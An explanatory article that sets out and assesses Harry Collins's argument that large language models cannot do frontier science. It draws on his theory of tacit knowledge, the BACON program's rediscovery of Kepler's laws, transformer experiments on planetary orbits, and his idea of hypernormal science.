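# Harry Collins's argument that large language models cannot do frontier science

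## Who Harry Collins is and what his essay argues

Harry Collins (born 1943) is a British sociologist of science best known for his study of gravitational wave physicists, which he has worked on for about 45 years. In September 2026 IAI TV, the online magazine of the Institute of Art and Ideas, published his essay *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Frontier science is research in which scientists have not yet agreed what to look for or what counts as data or a result. Collins argues that groups of scientists do this research by inventing new language for problems nobody foresaw, and that LLMs do not belong to those groups.

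The essay came out days after OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous one that mathematicians could not. Such a result makes people wonder whether discoveries in physics or biology will follow. Collins thinks they will not follow in the same way, based on a theory of human knowledge he developed long before LLMs existed.

### From a laser laboratory to books on AI

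Collins studies the sociology of scientific knowledge, or how scientists come to agree on what they know. In 1970 he wandered round the laboratories of the University of Essex looking for a subject for his master's thesis, and chose a research group that was trying to copy a new type of laser, according to Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021). He told the magazine that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate pieces of information, an idea that underlies most of what he has written about machines.

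Harry Collins earned his doctorate at the University of Bath and spent much of his career at Cardiff University. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) lists his current post as honorary professor at the Institute of Education, University College London.

Collins studied gravitational wave physicists by living among them and listening. Collins and Evans (2015) recall in *Expertise Revisited I* that by the end of the 1990s he was talking technical physics the way physicists did with each other, although he was not one. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO. Barish thought that work on a 40-metre prototype had taught his team enough about noise to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins, drawing on the case of a disaffected LIGO scientist, told him it had not. He later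 took part in what sociologists call an imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. Collins (2024) reports in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that he passed as a gravitational wave physicist twice.

Alongside this he wrote three books on AI: *Artificial Experts* (1990), *The Shape of Actions* (1998, with the philosopher Martin Kusch) and *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018). He has consistently complained that the builders of AI do not see that their machines must be able to join a society. In the 1990s he held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised. By 2024 he had softened this view, and he now thinks that LLMs succeed because they come closer to socialisation than any earlier machines did.

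In the 2024 paper, Collins admits that he has not kept up with the technology and wishes he understood the transformer, the network design LLMs are based on. In reply to a referee who thought the paper was out of date, he argues that an outsider like him may still criticise AI when the aim is to reproduce human intelligence, because human knowledge is his subject. This is a fair defence of his claims about people, but a weaker defence of his claims about what a machine cannot do by working differently from people.

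### How a large language model learns

An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first train it on enormous amounts of text from books, articles and the internet, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Mathematically, this lowers the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens), which is small when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that follow. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in fluent prose, including a question.

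Collins describes large language models as the predictive text on a phone, extended to whole paragraphs. He tried predictive text on his own word processor. When he typed "What is the highest mountain in t", the program offered "he world". He then made up a country called typlop grubston, wrote a couple of sentences about its mountains and began the same question about that country. When he reached the letter g, the program offered "rubston", having picked up the name he had just invented.

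A network that has had only this first training will continue a vile text as readily as a sensible one, so companies train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the network's answers, a second program learns from the rankings how to score new answers, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and likens the programmers to surrogate parents of a machine that had no childhood.

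Developers have since added a training stage that his account leaves out. The model works through mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever steps led to right answers. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), which Collins wrote with Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, builds its case on the premise that LLMs depend, at base, on statistical relationships in written text. The added stage complicates that premise because the model also learns from something besides other people's prose. But whoever writes the checker decides beforehand what counts as success, so Collins could reasonably answer that this training happens in what he calls a closed space, a task whose data, rules or entities somebody has fixed in advance.

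### Tacit knowledge, and talking without doing

Learning from text is a handicap because scientists do not write down everything they know. The unwritten part is usually called tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but have not put into words, or cannot. Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), and he insists on the division in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book.

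- Relational tacit knowledge could go into words but has not done so, because of habit or secrecy or because nobody knows that it matters. Chicago Reference, in a description of the book, explains it as what people could describe in principle if someone took the trouble.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is the body's. People can balance on a bicycle and cannot say how.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. Collins thinks that a person acquires it only by taking part in the group's life.

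Cycling shows the difference between the last two. A passage from the discussion of the book, reproduced by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), says that balancing needs only somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic needs collective knowledge as well. A cyclist in traffic has to know what drivers and pedestrians in that place expect of one another. On this account, collective knowledge is the kind that remains mysterious, because individuals only borrow it; no single speaker, for example, decides how a language will change.

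Scientists eventually write down much of their relational tacit knowledge, and LLMs can then learn it. Collins and Thorne add that an active field keeps producing more, so a learner that depends on text is always somewhat behind. Collective tacit knowledge is the harder obstacle because, in Collins's view, it cannot be acquired through any amount of reading.

"Tacit knowledge" has other meanings, and arguments that use them may not address Collins's claim. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, argues that LLMs can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990: rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour. Both could be right, because Budding's claim is about structure inside one network, while Collins's is about what a community has and how a newcomer comes to share it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026)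 discusses both positions and agrees with Collins and Thorne that collective tacit knowledge is located in communities.

Collins also distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about a field as its experts do without being able to do the work, and Collins had this kind when he argued with Barish. The second idea complicates his position on machines. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not act intelligently because they had no bodies. His critics pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth but talked fluently. Collins agreed with the critics about bodies. In a passage that Collins and Evans reprint, he imagines a lion cub with the capacity for conversation growing up among people.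 It would learn to talk about chairs as people do, "in spite of its funny legs".

This led to the strong interactional hypothesis, a bold conjecture that someone who has only talked with the experts can in principle do as well as the experts in any test that uses language alone. Collins and Evans did not really believe it. In 2007 they began a series of imitation games with blind people to find where it failed, and to their surprise they did not find such a point.

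So Collins cannot object to an LLM merely because it has never touched an interferometer, since on his own theory the right sort of talk would be enough for understanding. But Collins and Evans limit the hypothesis to individuals. A community cannot form or develop a language without the practices that go with it, and they suggest that someone who only talks with practitioners would gradually lose command of their language after losing touch with them. This bears directly on the essay's title, because such a person might learn a new scientific language perfectly well and still be unable to start one alone.

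### The fractal model of society

Collins explains how groups hold knowledge using what he calls the fractal model of society. A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole. Collins compares society to a cauliflower, whose florets are made of smaller florets. The cauliflower cannot exist without its florets, yet anyone can point to a single one. His diagram shows a country such as the UK as a cascade of ovals. The large ovals at the top represent what nearly everybody in the country learns, such as the native language, the difference between truth and lies, what counts as clean or dirty, and how close to walk to a stranger on the pavement. Ovals lower down represent groups such as Christians, footballers, plumbers and scientists. Physicists are below scientists, and gravitational wave physicists are below physicists. Each group has its own sub-language, and newcomers to any group must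 go through the same process of socialisation, in which they learn the group's language and judgement by immersion in its talk and activity.

The diagram includes shoelace wearers as a contrast. They are a mere set of people, because there is nothing tacit to learn about wearing shoelaces. The imitation game shows the difference, since anybody can pass as a shoelace wearer by lying, but someone who falsely claims to be a plumber will struggle when a plumber asks the questions.

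Small stick figures in the diagram represent individuals. Collins thinks individuals absorb their knowledge from the groups they pass through, as a thermometer takes on the temperature of the liquid around it, even though the knowledge feels to them as if it were in their own heads. He divides this process into three stages. Primary socialisation happens in the family, where a child learns spoken language and its first moral concepts. Secondary socialisation happens at school, which introduces written language. Tertiary socialisation happens in higher education, apprenticeship and specialist work.

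In this scheme, an LLM starts most of the way through the second stage, with everything on the internet available to it at once. Collins thinks that the early stages work because they are narrow. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, and he speculates that a child gets its first idea of truth from that constancy. He sees the same narrowness in research, where the groups that develop new ideas are generally small. Their members can meet often, learn to trust each other and "develop and share the new language that embeds the new concepts". They are also careful about letting strangers in. This account of research rests on decades of fieldwork by Collins and others. He acknowledges that his account of infancy is a guess, but the argument about frontier science does not depend on it.

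### The argument, premise by premise

The essay is a piece for general readers and Collins does not number his steps. Set out in order, they run as follows.

1. Computers succeed in closed spaces.
2. Frontier science is not a closed space. The scientists still have to decide what to look for, what to manipulate and what counts as a result.
3. To do science of that kind, one must mimic human intelligence. Faster and better calculation will not do.
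4. Human intelligence belongs to groups, as English belongs to the society of English speakers.
5. Individuals take in a group's knowledge by socialisation.
6. New science needs new language, which a group of practising scientists makes when it meets problems nobody foresaw.
7. LLMs are not members of such groups.

It follows that LLMs cannot do frontier science.

Collins accepts that a computer working in a closed space can make discoveries that people have not made, and even some that people never could make because they lack the speed or endurance. His examples include chess, medical X-rays and protein folding, as well as the 1980s program BACON, which found Kepler's laws in data that already fitted them. He can therefore deny that a machine's success at chess or in mathematics shows that it can also decide what counts as data, though such success does not show that it cannot, either.

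If people call a field closed whenever a machine does well in it, no success will ever count against Collins. Collins and Thorne nearly do this when they write that any domain in which computers make contributions of their own must be close to "hypernormal", Collins's word for a science so settled that progress consists of solving set puzzles. But they could avoid this problem, because they define such sciences by how little the researchers disagree about procedures and assumptions, and an observer can measure that before any machine is used in the field.

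The claim that intelligence belongs to groups is a weaker objection to LLMs than it first appears because, if true, it applies to people too. No speaker controls how English changes, and by the same reasoning no physicist does frontier science alone. An LLM that cannot establish a new scientific language by itself is then in the same position as any individual person. The fair comparison is between a human member of a research group and a machine that might join one.

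Collins's argument therefore depends mainly on three premises: that frontier science requires imitating human intelligence, that new science needs language made inside the group, and that LLMs are outside it.

The history of computer chess is a reason to be cautious about requiring machines to imitate human experts. Dreyfus argued that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, in a way no program could match, and, as Collins tells it, he predicted that no computer would beat one. Computers won anyway without imitating grandmasters, by calculating only a little further ahead than people had thought necessary. The best answer available to Collins is that the rules of chess settle who has won, whatever method the winner used, while no such rule exists yet at the frontier of a science. A finding there becomes a result when the people in the field accept it as one, so a machine would have to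 work to their standards, which are largely tacit, to produce results. I doubt a natural scientist would be wholly content with this answer, since experiments also come out one way or the other regardless of what anyone thinks.

 

A sociologist would reply that scientists first have to agree that the experiment was a proper test.

The essay's headline comes from the premise that doing science involves belonging to a community that can invent language for unforeseen problems, and the introductory note repeats this premise. According to Collins and Thorne, a new idea begins with almost no written record. A small, closed group of experts talks it over, often beside the apparatus, and most such ideas are dropped at that stage. Collins and Thorne call this talk spoken discourse, and they include emails and text messages between people who already know each other face to face. The ideas that survive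 go into informal writing, then preprints and journals, and the wording settles as agreement grows. LLMs come in late, when there is text to learn from. At the start, the statistics of the written record count against any new idea because hardly anyone has written about it.

This argument is more convincing about judging new ideas than about having them. An LLM assigns probabilities to sentences nobody has written and can produce such sentences on request, so a thin written record does not stop it from proposing something new. But a thin record does give it little basis for judging which of a hundred new proposals deserves a month's work. Collins and Thorne's account of science also allows for proposals from outside the expert community. They hold that novelty can come from individual brilliance, chance, eccentricity or even craziness, and that it becomes science only after an expert community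 has argued over it. If chance can supply a starting idea, it is hard to see why a machine could not. "Doing frontier science" may mean supplying an idea that a group takes up, or helping the group decide which ideas to take up. Collins's premises count mainly against an LLM doing the second.

The essay is milder about membership than its title suggests. Collins calls LLMs the most successful generation of AI so far and grants that they can "nearly succeed in mimicking membership" of groups that share a language. He says the remaining difference lies at the frontiers of science, where only people who know how to look will see it. His premise about membership is therefore a matter of degree, and observation can settle it.

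### Why consciousness does not come into it

Collins asks only whether AI can "mimic or reproduce" human intelligence, and he chose those verbs to avoid discussing inner states. He does not argue, as many critics of AI would, that an LLM cannot do science because it understands nothing. He writes that, for all he knows, everyone he has ever met may lack consciousness and emotions. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. Collins says he would be happy enough to live among zombies that good, and he asks whether anyone can build them.

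Collins uses a thought experiment to justify leaving consciousness out of his argument. He imagines a newborn child, fully conscious and miraculously able to read, whose only introduction to the world is the entire internet. Nobody talks to it or tells it what to trust. Collins thinks this child, like an LLM, would form no stable picture of the world. If he is right, making an LLM conscious would not fix the problem, which lies in how it learned about the world. The thought experiment shows what his theory implies but is not separate evidence for it.

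Because Collins sets consciousness aside, he asks only that an LLM seem to understand. If an LLM took part in a research group and its colleagues could not tell its judgement from a good physicist's, he could not object that it only seemed to understand. Collins and Thorne also make a separate claim, that when LLMs improve, "the intelligence is in the humans" whose writing they absorb. This claim is about who deserves the credit, and it could be true even of a machine that did excellent frontier science, just as a physicist can owe a debt to her teachers and still make discoveries of her own.

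### "Can't" and "not yet"

The strength of Collins's claim varies within the essay. The headline uses the word "can't". The introductory note, which is in the third person and so presumably by an editor, makes the stronger claim that without involvement with practising scientists, AI "can never make a genuine scientific discovery". In the body of the essay, Collins asks whether anyone can build a machine that passes for human, and answers "Not yet." He also thinks that frontier science requires the imitation of human intelligence, so his answer there must also be "not yet". He is equally cautious in his paper with Thorne, where they describe themselves as analysts and not prophets, and concede that their arguments are "not proof against tomorrow's unforeseeable developments".

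The strong reading is that LLMs are the wrong kind of thing to do frontier science, and the weak reading is that present LLMs do not do it because they lack a socialisation that some later machine might get. Collins has a reason for talking in the strong way while believing something closer to the weak one. At the end of his 2024 paper, he recommends that outside critics act as a "red team", a group that looks for flaws in another team's work, and tell the builders that they will "never" manage one thing without first doing another. If the critics turn out to be wrong, everyone has learned something. He thinks Dreyfus's mistake about chess was useful in this way. Even the note's "never" is conditional on involvement with practising scientists.

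Collins and Thorne name several barriers that keep LLMs out of scientists' conversations, some likely to last longer than others. One was the handling of speech, but they judge that AI is on or over the threshold of fluent conversation. Another is that nobody invites LLMs to the meetings, which scientists could change at any time. Collins and Thorne think it would be dangerous to change this carelessly, because science keeps control of its talk by restricting who takes part, and a machine that learned from speech of every sort would have no such boundary. That is a reason to choose carefully which conversations an LLM learns from, but it doesn't prove that the LLM would learn nothing from well-chosen ones.

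For the last obstacle, Collins and Thorne imagine placing an LLM among gravitational wave physicists to pick up understanding from their conversation, as Collins did for 45 years. They think it would still lack something that Collins also lacks, an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. Because he learned the specialty without one, they say, he could not make all the judgements the physicists made, although he could pass for one of them in an imitation game. An LLM would need to be socialised in order, from the wide groups at the top of the fractal down to the narrow ones. They do not call this impossible, and they suggest trying it as a way to run experiments on socialisation that nobody could ethically run on children.

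## BACON and Kepler's laws

Collins opens his essay with BACON, a series of computer programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s. The programs took tables of measurements and searched for laws that fitted them. Simon, a founder of AI, wanted to show that scientific discovery is a kind of problem solving and that a machine can do it. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that the way a scientist conceives a theory can't be analysed logically. A program that found a famous law with a few rules of thumb would be evidence against that view.

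One of the laws BACON found was Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Under this law, D³/P² has the same value for every planet, where D is the planet's average distance from the Sun and P is its period, the time it takes to orbit the Sun once.

### How the program reached the third law

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three rules BACON used to relate two quantities:

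- If one quantity rises as the other rises, work out their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, work out their product.
- If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

BACON adds a ratio or product to the table as a new column and treats it like any measured quantity, so its rules can build on their own results. Three planets are enough to show the steps, with distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in years.

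| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.387 | 1.000 | 5.200 |
| P | 0.241 | 1.000 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1.606 | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| D²/P | 0.621 | 1.000 | 2.280 |
| D³/P² | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the first rule gives the ratio D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies them to give D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the second rule applies again, and multiplying them gives D³/P². The three values of D³/P² differ by about 0.2 percent, so BACON uses the third rule to propose that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's law.

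The rules were not specific to planets. They also lead from a falling body's times and distances to distance divided by time squared, which stays between 9.75 and 9.83 in Langley and Zytkow's table. Alai's *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* lists Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric current among the program's other rediscoveries.

BACON could also introduce quantities that were not in the table. In one run it had the names, masses and initial temperatures of two substances, and their temperature after mixing. The final temperature varied with the substances, so BACON assigned a number to each one: 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. Physicists call this number specific heat. Alai objects that such a number is not a theory, because the program does not explain what the property is or why substances have it. This is right, but the example still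 shows that a machine given some variables can construct others.

### Clean data and the view from the Sun

Collins does not dispute that BACON found the pattern, but he objects that its data already fitted Kepler's laws, whereas Kepler had to separate data from noise. His earlier paper, *Simulating What?* (2011), says that a scientist in Kepler's position first judges which observations to trust, then does the calculation, and finally judges what other scientists will find credible. BACON did "only that calculating bit that sits in the middle". Collins grants that people find the calculation extremely hard and take skill at it as a sign of genius.

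Collins illustrates the other parts with Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge by watching charged drops of oil. Millikan ignored some drops that did not fit his view that charge comes in whole units. A rival, Felix Ehrenhaft, had measurements suggesting that it does not. Millikan judged correctly that physicists would accept his selection, and Collins remarks that nobody knows what a BACON-like machine would have concluded from both men's complete data.

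The programs' input supports him. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, reports that the first version, BACON.1, worked on three invented planets at distances 1, 4 and 9, with periods 1, 8 and 27. Langley and his colleagues admitted that they had chosen these numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that the formula P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10 fits them too, and suspects that the programmers set up the rules to find Kepler's law. That suspicion seems excessive, because the rules also found laws unrelated to planets. A formula with three adjustable constants can fit any three such points, and this one gives Mercury a slightly negative orbital period.

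Heeffer's evidence about a later version, BACON.3, is more damaging. The program used realistic distances for the six planets Kepler knew, within about 0.3 percent of Kepler's own. Instead of each planet's period, it was given the angle between the planet and a fixed star at various times, and it calculated how fast the angle changed. But these were angles as seen from the Sun. The Earth's rate, for example, is 0.986 degrees per day, which is 360 degrees divided by 365 days. An astronomer observing from the Earth would already need a theory of how the Earth and the planet move to calculate these angles. Heeffer found no table of such data in the book where Kepler published the law.

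### What Kepler did with Tycho's observations

Kepler went to work with the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe near Prague in 1600, and took over his observations after Tycho died the next year. The observations recorded where planets appeared in the sky, night by night, from a moving Earth. They did not include distances to the planets, so Kepler had to find a way to work them out.

For Mars, Kepler used the fact that the planet returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days. By then the Earth is about six weeks short of completing its second orbit, so two observations of Mars 687 days apart give lines of sight from two different places, which cross at Mars's position. This method requires knowing where the Earth was on both dates, so Kepler first had to correct the accepted theory of the Earth's orbit, and he used observations of Mars for that as well.

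Kepler also had to decide which disagreements between theory and observation mattered. One of his theories, with a circular orbit, put Mars in the wrong place by up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the apparent width of the Moon. An astronomer relying on ancient observations could have ignored this error, because those observations were no more accurate than that. Kepler was sure that Tycho's were more accurate, so he gave up the theory. He eventually found that the orbit was an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and published this result, now called his first law, in 1609.

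Kepler sometimes distrusted the data instead. Heeffer describes Kepler's study of refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water. The standard table came from the medieval writer Witelo, who had copied nearly all of it from the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. Kepler noticed that the steps between the entries changed by exactly half a degree, and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements to make them orderly. Ptolemy's figures for air and water fit r = 0.825i − 0.0025i² perfectly, where i is the angle at which light arrives and r the angle at which it continues, but the true law uses sines. A program that looked only for the best fit would therefore have returned the quadratic and missed the law.

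This is a strong example for Collins, though it does not show that only a member of a scientific community could have caught the problem. BACON had no information that people sometimes tidy their tables, but a program given that information can check a table for suspicious regularity.

The third law is a weaker example for Collins. By 1618 Kepler had good figures for the distances and periods, which put him in much the same position as BACON. He wrote that the idea came to him on 8 March, that he rejected it after a faulty calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May. It then agreed so well with his "seventeen years on Brahe's observations" that he thought he was dreaming. He did have to think of comparing the two quantities, after years of trying to explain the distances by other means, such as nested geometrical solids and musical proportions. In 1599 his musical scheme put Jupiter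 at 4.745 times the Earth's distance, against an observed value of 5.246. Heeffer concludes that Kepler did not get the law by searching for patterns in data, but admits that nobody knows exactly how he came to it. BACON shows that such a search could have produced the law once the figures were available. Collins's objection applies much better to the years spent producing those figures.

### The argument in Social Studies of Science

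In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak argued in the journal *Social Studies of Science* that discovery by programs like BACON empirically refuted the "strong programme" in the sociology of scientific knowledge. David Bloor and the other Edinburgh sociologists behind the programme held that one should look for social causes of all scientific beliefs, including true ones. A computer has no social class, career or colleagues to please, so if it gets from the data to the same law as Kepler, social causes seem unnecessary to explain how anyone finds that law.

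Collins replied to Slezak in the same issue with *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge* (1989). His 2011 paper, which refers readers to that reply for a critique of BACON, gives the main difficulty for Slezak. Collins argues that one has to be embedded in the society of scientists to know what counts as data, because what counts depends on what scientists will find credible. The people who prepared BACON's input had already decided this before the program started, so the program's isolation from society proves little.

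The reply refutes the claim that BACON did science in isolation, but it does not show that social causes shaped the law. A sociologist would also have to show that another community would have prepared a different table, which is hard to believe for the planets' periods. Babylonian and Greek astronomers, whose beliefs about the heavens were very different from Kepler's, also found that Jupiter takes about twelve years to go round the sky. Millikan's oil drops are a better case for Collins, because two capable physicists did get different data there.

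In the case of Kepler's third law, the angles given to BACON.3 contradict Simon's claim that his group's programs made historical discoveries from "essentially the same initial conditions" as the human discoverers. Simon commented on the debate in the same journal in 1991. According to Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, he had already acknowledged in a 1988 paper with Deepak Kulkarni that the programs did not deal with where data come from. Simon and Kulkarni responded with KEKADA, a program that modelled how the biochemist Hans Krebs chose his experiments when he discovered the ornithine cycle, the process by which the liver makes urea.

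Langley and Zytkow also acknowledged that people gave BACON its variables and suggested values for them, and that the program did not change its plan in response to what it found. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, could change its plan to a limited extent. After finding a law, it tried larger and larger values until the law failed, then narrowed down the point of failure by repeatedly halving the interval. For a mixture of water and mercury, it could find the temperature range in which the law of mixing held. It ran these experiments in a simulation, where equipment did not fail.

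One objection Downes makes to KEKADA is close to Collins's theory of knowledge. Krebs's assistant, Kurt Henseleit, did much of the experimental work and kept the laboratory notes while Krebs worked on theory, but KEKADA represented their work as the thinking of one person. Downes adds that a programmer could in principle model two problem solvers who combine their results. He criticizes Simon's focus on the individual, but this criticism is no reason to think that machines cannot work in groups.

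### A transformer trained on orbits

BACON, with its three rules, was not a language model and no longer represents what AI can do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, to predict planetary orbits. They wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler could, also learns the law of gravitation that Newton used to explain them.

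They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and turned each into a sequence of planetary positions. The transformer, which had 109 million weights, learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training it further on small sets of new examples and watching how it generalised. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A network that relied on these quantities should give similar answers for systems in which they are similar. This one often gave different answers for very similar systems and similar answers for very different ones.

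They then trained it to predict gravitational force. In our solar system, after seeing the true forces for 1 percent of the points, it predicted the rest badly. For a larger test, they used 10,000 solar systems and ran a separate program to find a formula that matched the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The program found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

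This result supports the half of Collins's objection that concerns choosing the right variables. The transformer had perfectly clean data but did not find a law of the kind BACON found easily. BACON was given distance and period, while the transformer was given only coordinates and had to work out which quantities mattered. Being given the right variables was evidently a large part of BACON's success. The experiment doesn't test the other half of the objection, about separating data from noise, because the simulated orbits contained no bad observations.

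The force test was harder than it looks, because a planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, and Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another. The transformer therefore had little information from which to infer the masses, while the comparison model received them directly. This may explain part of the failure, but a network that had learned Newtonian gravity should at least have made the force weaker at greater distances, and three of the five formulas do not include distance.

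The transformer's small size is another possible explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the largest language models are about ten thousand times bigger, and that abilities sometimes appear with scale. But Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving them the data in the prompt. These models also produced strange force laws, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text. All three models are now old, so their failure is weak evidence about current ones.

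In the most informative reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each one as a separate token, so the network had to learn during training which intervals were close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network without an accurate representation of distance has little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

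In a simpler experiment with waves, they measured how the error in the network's map depends on the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens T. The error was roughly 0.52 × V^1.33 / T^1.15. By this formula, a map with twice as many intervals needs about 2.2 times as many training tokens to be equally good.

They then gave the network plain numbers for the coordinates, added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up when it predicted many steps ahead, and limited how many past positions it could use. With a long stretch of the orbit, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, but with only the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. Over short time steps, Newtonian mechanics needs only the present position and the one before it to give the next, so restricting the network to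 recent positions favours Newton's solution.

Transformers can therefore learn Newtonian forces from orbits, and the 2025 failure was largely due to design. Collins could reply that Liu and colleagues knew which answer they wanted and adjusted the network until it appeared. Liu and colleagues answer that their changes are general and contain very little information about gravity. This is fair, since most physical processes depend more on their recent state than on the distant past. But someone who did not know Newton's law would have had two networks that both predicted well, one Keplerian and one Newtonian, and would have needed a reason to prefer the Newtonian one.

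### Variables from raw data

Other researchers have let machines find the variables themselves. In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University gave a neural network only video of moving objects, such as a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. Physicists describe the state of a double pendulum with four variables, two angles and two speeds of rotation. The program estimated that it needed about 4.7 variables. It could predict the motion using the ones it constructed, but the researchers could not fully say what those variables stood for.

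This answers the claim that a machine must always receive its variables from people. It is a weaker answer on the choice of data, because the researchers picked the pendulum, pointed the camera at it and knew that the camera captured everything important. Kepler could not be sure that Tycho's records contained everything important.

An LLM might do better here than any of these programs. BACON had only a table of data, while an LLM has been trained on texts about refraction, faulty instruments and researchers who tidy their results. Given Tycho's observations, it could look up how far historians trust them and treat an error of eight arcminutes accordingly. To test Collins's objection, an LLM would have to judge data from a new instrument whose reliability nobody has yet written about. Tycho had published descriptions of his instruments in 1598, which Kepler could read, but Kepler had also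 worked with him.

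## Protein folding and the sciences Collins calls hypernormal

Collins counts protein folding among the discoveries that machines can make because he considers molecular biology a "hypernormal" science. He argues that molecular biologists explore a domain of fixed entities and relationships that they no longer disagree about, and that machines have more resources for exploring it. This concession makes his position more believable than denying that machines can make any discoveries. It also makes it easy for him to dismiss any success by a machine by calling the field hypernormal, unless the term has a definition that doesn't depend on what machines can do.

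### What makes a science hypernormal

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "normal science" for everyday research within a framework that a field takes for granted, and he described it as puzzle-solving. Collins, Shrager and colleagues (2023), in *Hypernormal science and its significance*, find that description too simple, because researchers in most sciences go on disagreeing about methods and assumptions. They use "hypernormal" for areas where such disagreement has become almost impossible. Agreement grows in stages:

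1. The scientists agree on the basic concepts.
2. They agree on the principles of the experiments that bear on those concepts.
3. They agree on which particular experiments and apparatus work best.
4. They all speak the field's language fluently, so that specialists with different skills can work together.
5. They all share the practical skills too, so that anyone can take over anyone else's task with little preparation.

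Normal science never gets beyond the fourth stage. After the fifth, commercial firms can take on parts of the work, then people with no scientific training can, and finally machines might. Collins and Thorne say that researchers in a hypernormal science reach this agreement by the time they finish a PhD, after which only time and resources limit their progress.

In gravitational wave physics, by contrast, a physicist with a new PhD is just entering the field's deepest disagreements. Even after the first detections, physicists had not settled whether a powerful signal in a single detector counts as a detection or whether two detectors must register it.

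Much of the evidence from molecular biology comes from two outsiders who learned parts of the field quickly and later became co-authors of the 2023 paper. Jeff Shrager, who had trained in computer science and cognitive psychology, studied textbooks on the train to work. He volunteered in a laboratory at Stanford in 1999, joined it full time the next summer and kept a diary. His colleagues followed a manual of procedures so complete that he compared it to *The Joy of Cooking*. He ordered custom-made pieces of DNA on the web, which came by courier in two vials that looked empty, and he added water. In about a year he learned enough to complete an experiment that identified one of the genes protecting cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, from damage in bright light.

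The criticism of his published result is more informative than how quickly he learned. Critics objected that he had switched his lights on and off, whereas real dawns and dusks are gradual. Nobody asked whether he, a near-beginner, had grown the microbes properly or knocked out the right genes.

Shannon Conley, who joined a laboratory as an "embedded humanist", learned within days to copy DNA using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The biologists used her results in lectures. The Human Genome Project relied even less on scientific training. Its British team first planned to have seventeen groups of ten people do the same work in parallel. When that went badly, it divided the work into small routine tasks. John Sulston, who led the British effort, recruited people without academic qualifications, partly by testing how well they used a pipette.

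These few vivid stories are not a survey. Shrager's diary is the best evidence among them because he published it in 2004, before he knew the details of Collins's work. Collins and his co-authors also suggest that molecular biologists reached agreement so easily because PCR and the gene-editing tool CRISPR both rely on enzymes found in bacteria, so nobody could dispute that the underlying machinery works.

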